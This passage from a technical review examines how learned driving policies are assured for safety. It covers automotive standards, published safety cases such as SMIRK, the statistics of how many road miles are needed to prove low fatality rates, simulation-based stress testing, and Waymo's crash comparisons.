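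The exposure rating is also hard to apply because rare situations add up. A fatal, uncontrollable hazard in a very unlikely situation has a total of only 7, which gives level A. That is reasonable for a single situation, but a thousand kinds of situation that each arise on one trip in ten million together arise on one trip in 10,000. ISO 26262 does not allow engineers to lower a level by dividing situations too finely, but this rule is hard to apply when nobody has a full list of the situations.

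### Where learned policies depart from the standard

Salay and colleagues worked from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. A second edition followed in 2018, but the basic conflict remains. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) still describes the standard as designed for deterministic software with boundaries that engineers specify in advance.

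The first difficulty is specifying what the system must recognise. "Stop for a pedestrian" is clear enough as a safety goal, and the braking formula is easy to specify, but "pedestrian" is hard to define. A rule that requires two legs and an upright posture leaves out a wheelchair user and a child crouching to pick up a ball. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise such categories partly from examples, which is why engineers use machine learning. They suggest partial specifications where possible. For instance, if no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, a simple check can discard taller detections. Such checks can remove some false alarms, but they can't find a person the network has missed.

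Training data takes the place of the missing specification. Because it consists of examples, it is necessarily incomplete. If a network reproduces all of them, that is evidence only that training worked. Engineers can write requirements for the data, such as a range of ages, clothing and distances, and check how well the examples cover it. This restores some of the traceability that ISO 26262 requires, but only for the features the engineers thought to list.

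A learned component also has no readable design to review. Salay and colleagues examined the 34 techniques that the standard lists for individual software units and found that about 40% do not apply to a learned component. One example is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, since a trained network has no variable names in that sense. Other techniques carry over, such as fault injection, which engineers can do by breaking connections in the network. But the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged are mostly those for the lower integrity levels, where safety depends on them less.

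End-to-end networks are the hardest case, because they have no separate units to specify and test. An engineer may find a group of neurons that responds to pedestrians, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange it. Evidence about one version is therefore of little use in judging the next, including a version retrained to correct a known failure. Salay and colleagues advised against end-to-end learning for this reason. Several developers have since adopted it, some with a conventionally engineered checker alongside.

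The last mismatch is that engineers expect correct code to meet its requirement every time, whereas a learned component always has some error rate, which testing can only estimate. Salay and colleagues add that training data may underrepresent safety-critical cases because they are rarer, so a pedestrian detector with a low error rate could still miss every wheelchair user. They doubt that more or better data alone can make the error rate low enough for high integrity levels. They also recommend fault tolerance, such as several pedestrian detectors with different designs and training data.

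A mistake in the training data or the learning algorithm eventually shows up as a wrong output for some input, just as a programming error does. Salay and colleagues conclude that the standard's existing methods for analysing the consequences of a failure still work. Engineers can say very precisely what happens if the car fails to see a pedestrian, but they can't predict when that failure will occur.

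### What later standards add

ISO 21448:2022 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a working camera may fail to pick out a person in dark clothes against a low sun, which is not a malfunction under ISO 26262. Hodge and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to show that the car handles the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

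Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can treat the same hazard differently. In their example, a car is meant to offer hands-off driving only on motorways, but its perception software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway. The car offers the feature there, and the driver accepts. The hazard is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, a total of 6, so ISO 26262 classes it as QM. ISO 21448 requires further assessment of any hazard with severity and controllability ratings above zero, however unlikely the situation, which is a real improvement for rare failures.

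Developers must justify how much risk they allow to remain. Two accepted principles are that the system should be at least as good as what it replaces and that the developer should reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Abbaspour and colleagues use a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. That is nearly 150 times the rate of road deaths per mile with human drivers, though most undesired events would not kill anyone. To compare the two rates, a developer would have to estimate what share of undesired events would be fatal.

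ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, supplements the other two standards. It requires developers to link each safety requirement for an AI component to requirements for its data, test the component alone and within the vehicle, monitor it in operation, and reapprove it after any change. According to Hodge and colleagues, it also calls for synthetic edge cases (artificial scenarios at the limits of what the system should handle). They point out that the document specifies what developers must achieve but not how to measure it.

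An example from Abbaspour and colleagues shows why that freedom matters. For the component that recognises whether the car is on a suitable road, they propose at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one error in ten hours. If the component classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and the first limit alone would allow 1,800 errors. Someone who checked only the percentage could approve a component that makes an error every 20 seconds on average.

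ISO/TS 5083 (2025) is a broader framework for cars that drive themselves under set conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) describe it as extending ISO 26262 to cars without a driver as the fallback. It incorporates the ideas of ISO 21448 and treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation. The researchers, one of whom is at the self-driving company Wayve, warn that standards alone are a weak basis for approving an end-to-end system, because few validated standards exist for such systems.

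UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is organised around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets no maximum failure rate for a car. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) contrast it with a common reading of ISO 26262, in which engineers assemble the argument just before release. Under UL 4600, development can start from the argument, so the team knows early which evidence about pedestrians it will need. Loba and colleagues acknowledge that ISO 26262 also allows this.

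Regulators have now taken the same approach. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system, which covers how the company identifies and handles risk. A companion Global Technical Regulation serves as a model for national rules. The proposal for it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines simulation, track tests and road tests with monitoring and reporting after deployment.

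The UN rules on automated driving systems require that a system pose no unreasonable risk, which is a matter of judgement rather than a set failure rate. A manufacturer still has to persuade an authority that its car's failures to stop for pedestrians are rare enough. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

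### A safety case for pedestrian braking

Carmakers rarely publish complete safety cases, but a Swedish research project published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows a method from the University of York called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). The method has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage ends in its own argument, and together the arguments rest on 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

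The main claim is that the learned component meets its safety requirements under very restricted conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that look unlike the training data, and a few simple rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes if the first network detects a pedestrian and neither the anomaly detector nor the rules reject the result.

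Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The system could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something harmless, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do nothing about sudden ghost braking.

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images. These showed three human figures that had played no part in training (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker), along with cubes and pyramids. The main results were:

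| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved that problem but also rejected many real people, so the number of pedestrians missed within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. Both figures are within the 7% limit, so the safety case allows this eighteenfold increase in exchange for less false braking. This may be the right choice for a car with a driver, but the balance would be different in a driverless car, where nobody else can brake.

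The limits themselves are weakly justified. The 93% figure comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues then checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but they didn't derive it from an acceptable number of deaths.

These averages also hide weaker performance on pedestrians partly outside the camera's view. The complete system detected 78% of them, compared with about 97% overall. Only 1,031 images showed such a pedestrian, so even if the system had missed them all, the miss rate within 50 metres would have been at most 4.0%, still well within the limit.

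The misses also cluster. Within 80 metres the system missed a pedestrian in about 1.9% of images. If the misses were independent, about 0.3% of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but 2.3% did. One would expect this from a systematic failure, because a person looks much the same a tenth of a second later. SMIRK's design can make the clustering worse, since an object stays rejected once the anomaly detector has rejected it.

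Finally, the team tested the whole system in 25 driving scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations of speed, distance and other factors so that every pair of values appeared at least once. The car was required to begin braking at the first opportunity, and it passed all 25 tests. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them, once at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. In that scenario the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car.

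SMIRK shows that a team can write a complete safety case for a learned component, though the case is very large even for a toy setting. It helps little with rare failures, because twenty-five scenarios will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand encounters, and a simulated road contains only the objects that someone put there. Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

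### Arguments for policies that learn by acting

SMIRK learned from labelled images, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this case. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, replaces the datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers don't see while they build the policy.

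They try it on a small simulated delivery vehicle. It has to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle on no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The policy passed the developers' own tests. The verification team then tested it from random positions and from positions close to the obstacle:

| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
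|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise revising the plans. The verification plan exposed a weakness that the average over random starts had hidden.

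The example also shows how easily an average can end up as safety evidence. The hazard analysis had found that 20 or more steps in unsafe zones could damage the goods on a single mission, but the tests measured the average over all missions. With an average of 15.5, many missions could still have been far above 20. The success rate of 60.8% is also uncertain, because with 500 missions its standard error is about two percentage points. A tolerance of one collision in ten is far too high for a road vehicle.

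For vision-language-action models, Yu and colleagues provide two templates for parts of a safety case. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions from passengers, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both cover situations such as junctions, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. The usual hazard analysis lists only what can go wrong, so to fill in the templates, Yu and colleagues add "safe events" in which following an instruction has a good outcome. An argument has to cover the instruction and the situation together, because "stop here" may be sensible beside a kerb but deadly on a level crossing.

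They apply the templates to SimLingo, the camera-based driving model from the earlier discussion of closed-loop training. The top claim of the resulting safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the CARLA simulator. The paper gives no failure rates to support this claim, and Zhong and colleagues found that SimLingo often failed in unfamiliar simulated situations. The templates usefully list what a developer has to show, but completing them doesn't make the top claim true.

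### Complete on paper and still wrong

Critics have long argued that safety cases are prone to bias, because the people who write them usually want the product approved and may build the argument around whatever evidence is easiest to get. Loba and colleagues warn that piling up documents doesn't produce a valid argument, and that this bias has contributed to serious accidents, including in aviation.

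One example is the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case did not properly identify the fire hazard, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Even the careful SMIRK safety case contains a slip of this kind. Its written requirement is that the system should miss a pedestrian at most once per five-image sequence in 99% of sequences, so 1% may fail, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. The measured 2.3% therefore passes the test but breaks the written requirement, even though the safety case's authors had inspected it before publication.

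Supporters of safety cases reply that an explicit argument at least gives others something to check. Anyone can find the SMIRK discrepancy because the requirements and results are public, whereas an error in an engineer's private judgement would stay hidden. They also propose better methods. Chen and colleagues build on Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that requires people writing a safety case to look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

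For SMIRK, one defeater would be that all the simulated pedestrians came from a catalogue of eight figures. The team could add more figures or narrow the claim to people who resemble those eight. Another defeater would be that the anomaly detector rejects real people. The team would then have to defend the increase in misses instead of just noting that it is within the limit.

Answering defeaters works well against carelessness and wishful thinking but less well against rare failures, because people have to think of a defeater before they can answer it. Chen and colleagues concede that driving conditions are too varied for tests to cover them all. Every learned policy therefore faces the defeater that it may contain a dangerous error no test has yet triggered. Developers cannot refute this with design documents. They can only show that such errors are rare, using driving in which none appeared,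 and the strength of that evidence depends on how much driving there was.

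## How much testing shows that a failure is rare

Suppose that a driving policy covers $n$ miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is $\lambda$ deaths per mile, and every mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of such a clean record is

$$(1-\lambda)^n\approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of $\lambda$ at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

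$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After a million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate is about three per million miles. A car with a higher rate would drive that far without a death less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set the length of a road test, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The paper adds that the test routes must cover the relevant hazardous scenarios well enough, since a long test without failures on easy roads would also satisfy the formula.

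*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the formula to the 2013 US fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless fleet has now driven on the order of 275 million miles.

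A safe car can easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the limit on the death rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

### Estimating a rate and proving an improvement

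A test record with no deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate. Estimating the rate itself requires observing some deaths. With $x$ deaths, the 95% margin of error is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles.

Proving that a car is safer than human drivers takes longer still if the difference is small. If the human rate is $\lambda_0$ and the car's true rate is $\lambda_1$, the distance is

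$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

The first number in the numerator sets the confidence level at 95%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The formula gives 11 billion miles for a car whose fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, and 215 billion for one whose rate is 5% below.

Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

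| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That a rate 20% below the human one is an improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

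A fleet can therefore show that it injures fewer people long before it can show that it kills fewer. Fewer injuries are evidence of fewer deaths only if the two fall together. Human drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for every death, but that ratio may not hold for a learned policy, which could avoid most minor collisions and still make a few deadly errors at high speed.

These distances are minimums because the calculation assumes the human rate is known exactly. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the human rate changes over time. In 1994, for example, the US rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

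### Earlier work on ultra-reliable software

Aviation and nuclear engineers faced this problem decades before developers of driverless cars did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, or over a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

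A failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour has been called "ultrareliability". At 30 miles an hour, the fatality rate for human drivers is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about three times that limit. A car ten times as safe would fall below it.

Extrapolating from a falling failure rate can still require an impractical amount of testing. In reliability growth modelling, engineers test a program, fix each bug they find, and fit a curve to the failure rate as it falls. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed bugs. According to the fitted curve, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. Even if the curve held that far beyond the data, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

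Testing reveals frequent bugs first, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, illustrate this with a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio had risen to 70. Each further improvement in reliability took proportionally more testing.

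They also asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of a further period $t$ without failure, after a clean period $t_0$, is

$$P(\text{no failure during } t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 275 million miles without a failure, the chance of another 275 million without one is only 50%. Predictions over shorter distances are much easier to support. After ten million miles without a failure, the chance of one more million without one is 91%.

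This favours releasing a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer uses a system's safe operation so far to justify a limited period of further operation. Exposure stays small while the evidence is weak, so the public still carries some risk, but much less than if the whole fleet started at once.

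### What prior evidence can add

Before a car reaches the road, developers know something about it from simulation, design reviews and tests of its safety systems. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with road-test results. It usually needs a full prior probability distribution over all possible failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. When failures are very rare, the choice of distribution can determine the conclusion.

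Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied a version to vehicles in which an assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the car meets an ambitious target rate $\epsilon$. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

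Suppose that the claim is a fatality rate of at most $p$, which is less strict than $\epsilon$. For a clean record, the worst case puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the target and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The confidence after $n$ clean miles is then

$$P(\lambda\le p)\ \ge\ \frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

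Setting this to 95% gives

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}\right)$$

In the example by Zhao and colleagues, $p$ is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and the target is a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure before testing that the car meets the target needs 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. One who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

The reduction in required test miles comes almost entirely from the prior belief. The 69 million miles reduce the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying the initial 90% confidence with simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. That confidence would be reasonable for a component that only has to stop the car after a fault. It is harder to defend for a safety filter that depends on learned perception, and there is little basis for it with an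 end-to-end policy that has no separate checker.

The conclusion is also sensitive to a single death, which by the same theorem raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor's initial belief that the car meets the target includes the possibility that it is nearly perfect, with a rate as low as one death in 10¹⁵ miles in this example. A death would be extremely unlikely in such a car, so under the worst-case distribution it removes most of the assessor's initial confidence.

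Assessors who find this excessive, because one death in 69 million miles could be bad luck, can give reasons beforehand why the failure rate could not be that low. The method's main benefit is that it shows how much a claim depends on such assumptions.

### Why miles do not simply add up

All these calculations assume that the car and its driving conditions stay the same, but developers update their software often. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, using 20 successive releases for five million miles each. The upper limit on the death rate is three per 100 million miles if the releases are equivalent, but 60 per 100 million, about 55 times the human rate, if only the latest release's miles count.

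*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test evidence must come from the same version of the software, and that each version needs some road testing. Discarding all earlier miles seems reasonable after a network is retrained, because the effects of retraining are hard to confine, but wasteful when an update changes only the map display. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an ordinary bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse than the old one it could be.

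Conservative Bayesian inference allows positions in between. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million clean miles from the earlier example, and the developer believes with probability $\phi$ that version B is at least as safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how far version B must drive before the same claim holds for it:

| Belief that B is at least as safe as A | Further clean miles for B |
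|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that B is no worse than A, B needs more miles than A did. A's record, however good, cannot remove the 20% doubt that B is worse, so the evidence has to come from B's own driving. B also needs more miles because the assessor of A started with a strong belief about A's actual failure rate, while the belief about B concerns only how it compares with A.

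The same table applies when unchanged software moves from city A to city B. Developers often have good reason to expect an update to improve the software, but 99% confidence that it made nothing worse is a demanding standard for a retrained network. A company that updates every few weeks would also have to drive the additional 19 million miles before each new release.

### Near misses, takeovers and incomplete records

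Developers can get results sooner by counting more frequent events, such as near misses. But a new release could halve near misses by keeping larger gaps and still fail to detect overturned lorries, so its crash rate might barely change. Developers can use the old ratio of near misses to crashes to estimate the new crash rate only if the release changes both rates by the same proportion, and they need crash data to check that.

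Data on disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over, have a similar weakness. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found the models useful for planning tests. The 2020 paper argues against using such trends for safety claims. The disengagement rate depends partly on when safety drivers choose to step in, and it can fall overall while a rare fault remains.

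It also matters whether the test records distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows or blocks each action the policy proposes. It can fail by blocking a safe action or by allowing a dangerous one. Their illustrative log contains 50,000 decisions with two failures of each kind. If the log recorded only the total of four failures, an assessor could not tell how many were dangerous.

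Salako and Muhammad show that a pessimistic assumption about the missing detail can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Similarly, according to the 2020 paper, the worst-case distribution for one question, such as the expected failure rate, can be optimistic for another, such as confidence in an upper limit.

If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, even a detailed log does not record whether there would have been one otherwise. Analysts have to reconstruct the alternative from the recording, usually by simulation, so some of the evidence from real roads depends on a model of how other drivers would have behaved.

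### Finding failures and estimating their probability

Faster testing can aim to find failures, which gives engineers something to fix, or to estimate their probability, which helps a regulator decide whether the car is safe enough. A method that succeeds at finding failures may contribute little to estimating how likely they are.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare ordinary driving with searching for unusual scenarios as ways to find faults. They use the example of "5,000-year bugs", which each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one bug that causes a failure every five years improves safety as much as fixing a thousand of these. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the five-year bug first, while a search for unusual scenarios may find hundreds of 5,000-year bugs and miss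 it. They conclude that neither approach is always better, and that covering every category on a list of scenarios does not measure how much risk remains.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures by using a learned adversary to control the uncertain parts of a simulation. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* describes an earlier application in which these were a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. The adversary receives a reward for causing a collision, and a higher reward if the events leading to it are likely. A crash caused by one hesitant pedestrian would therefore bring a higher reward than a crash that needs a sprinting pedestrian and three sensor faults at once.

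The search finds a plausible crash that engineers can study, but it doesn't give a crash rate, because many other sequences of events may also end in a crash. It may also keep finding the same type of failure. If the simulator's noise model is wrong, the search ranks the crashes wrongly and may report one that could never happen on the road.

Rare-event simulation estimates probabilities instead. Plain random sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure a failure probability of one in a billion to within 10%. Importance sampling, described earlier, can reduce this number. When failures are too rare to learn from, the algorithms in the same paper approach them in stages:

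1. Run a batch of simulations and temporarily count the worst few per cent as failures, even if nothing crashed.
2. Train the simulation to produce such outcomes more often.
3. Run another batch and raise the standard for a failure, until only real failures count.
4. Use the importance weights to calculate how often those failures would occur under normal conditions.

The algorithms also learn several ways of producing failures, which reduces the risk of missing a whole type of failure. The paper tests them on balancing a pendulum, a far simpler problem than traffic. In this kind of method, an error in the simulated probabilities directly causes an error in the final estimate.

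### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) pursued both aims in realistic traffic. They trained the background vehicles around the car under test rather than the car's own policy.

Their first experiment trained a network to find failures. The network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points whenever the tested car crashed. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because almost none of its data related to crashes. The dense version discards every moment without immediate danger and joins the remaining ones together, so that the reward for a crash reaches the decisions that led to it. It discarded 99.3% of time steps and learned to cause crashes, including one in which three vehicles boxed the car in. The experiment did not measure how often such failures would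 happen.

The second experiment estimated the crash rate. Background vehicles mostly drove normally, following a model built from recorded human driving. At certain moments, a selected vehicle made a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability, and importance weights corrected the estimate for the added danger. The training reward penalised crashes that had large importance weights, because a few of these would make the estimate noisy.

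On a 400-metre stretch of simulated two-lane road, the car crashed in 0.3% of tests in the trained traffic, compared with about one test in six million in normal traffic. Each crash in the trained traffic therefore counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. The table shows how many tests each approach needed for a margin of error of about 30%:

| Test | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Acceleration |
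|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane road, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane road, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

In the last two tests, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware drove on physical tracks in Michigan among virtual vehicles. The two figures for normal traffic are calculations, because nobody drove those millions of tests.

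This speedup is a large practical gain, particularly for frequent software updates. The researchers also reused the trained traffic, without retraining it, to test a second simulated driving model, and again got an accurate estimate about a thousand times faster. A developer could in principle check each new release this way instead of starting the mileage count again.

The method can still underestimate the crash rate. This happened when Feng and colleagues let the traffic that generated the training data change along with the learned behaviour. They noticed the error because they also had more than 200 million ordinary simulations to compare with. A developer who uses the method to avoid running those simulations could not check the result this way.

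The results cover crashes of any severity. On the two-lane road, these were nearly 60 times as common per mile as deaths are when humans drive. The study mainly varies the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and leaves out weather, roadworks and most other conditions that could cause errors in a car's perception.

### Errors in the simulator

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, by which they mean that it agrees on average with the crash rate in their model of normal traffic. The crash rate on real roads may be different:

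$$\hat p-p_{\text{road}}=(\hat p-p_{\text{model}})+(p_{\text{model}}-p_{\text{road}})$$

Running more tests shrinks the first difference, and faster testing shrinks it sooner, but neither changes the second. If real drivers make the critical manoeuvres twice as often as simulated drivers do, the true crash rate could be about twice the estimate, even if the reported margin of error is tiny.

The zero-failure bound also applies to the traffic model. If 100,000 hours of recordings contain no driver reversing on a motorway, the true rate could be close to zero, but the 95% upper limit is three such drivers per 100,000 hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet one about every three days.

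*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. The studies it cites show that different simulators can give different results for the same driving system, and that failures found in simulation may only partly recur on a physical vehicle. A simulator that is too easy makes engineers overconfident in the system, and unrealistic hazards lead them to look for faults that do not exist.

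About three-quarters of the 235 studies try to reduce the gap between simulation and real driving, most often by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 measure more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that realistic images do not show that a car will behave the same way on the road, or that it would pass a real test because it passed a simulated one.

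Some parts of the gap between simulation and reality are easier to bound than others. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a limit on how far a system's average next state can be from a model's prediction, for every state and action, and proves that the limit holds with a chosen probability. This suits physical motion, such as how a car responds to braking, but it does not measure how often another driver will run a red light.

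For the overall risk, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose measuring "risk estimation fidelity", or whether tests on synthetic data lead to the same risk estimate as tests on the road. This is the right comparison for a safety claim, but it needs road data on the event in question. If 20 of 500 road scenarios end in a near miss, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 6%, so a simulator that is wrong by a third could pass the comparison. For fatal crashes, a direct comparison would need the hundreds of millions of road miles that the simulator was meant to replace.

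## Driverless fleets with low crash rates and repeated failures

One company now has hundreds of millions of road miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance:

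| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals apply the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, and treat the human rate as known. For three crashes, the limits $L$ and $U$ on the expected number satisfy

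$$\sum_{k=3}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-L}L^k}{k!}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\frac{e^{-U}U^k}{k!}=0.025$$

which gives 0.6 and 8.8. Dividing by 58 leaves between 1% and 15% of the human figure. The reduction in serious crashes is therefore large even at the pessimistic end, although it rests on only three events.

### How the comparison works

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires driverless operators to file. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo then weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because the benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix.

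People don't report every crash to the police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for all injuries. The human rate of serious crashes may therefore be too low, which would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. But Waymo's own count of serious crashes may also be too low, because it classifies a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five cities has much snow.

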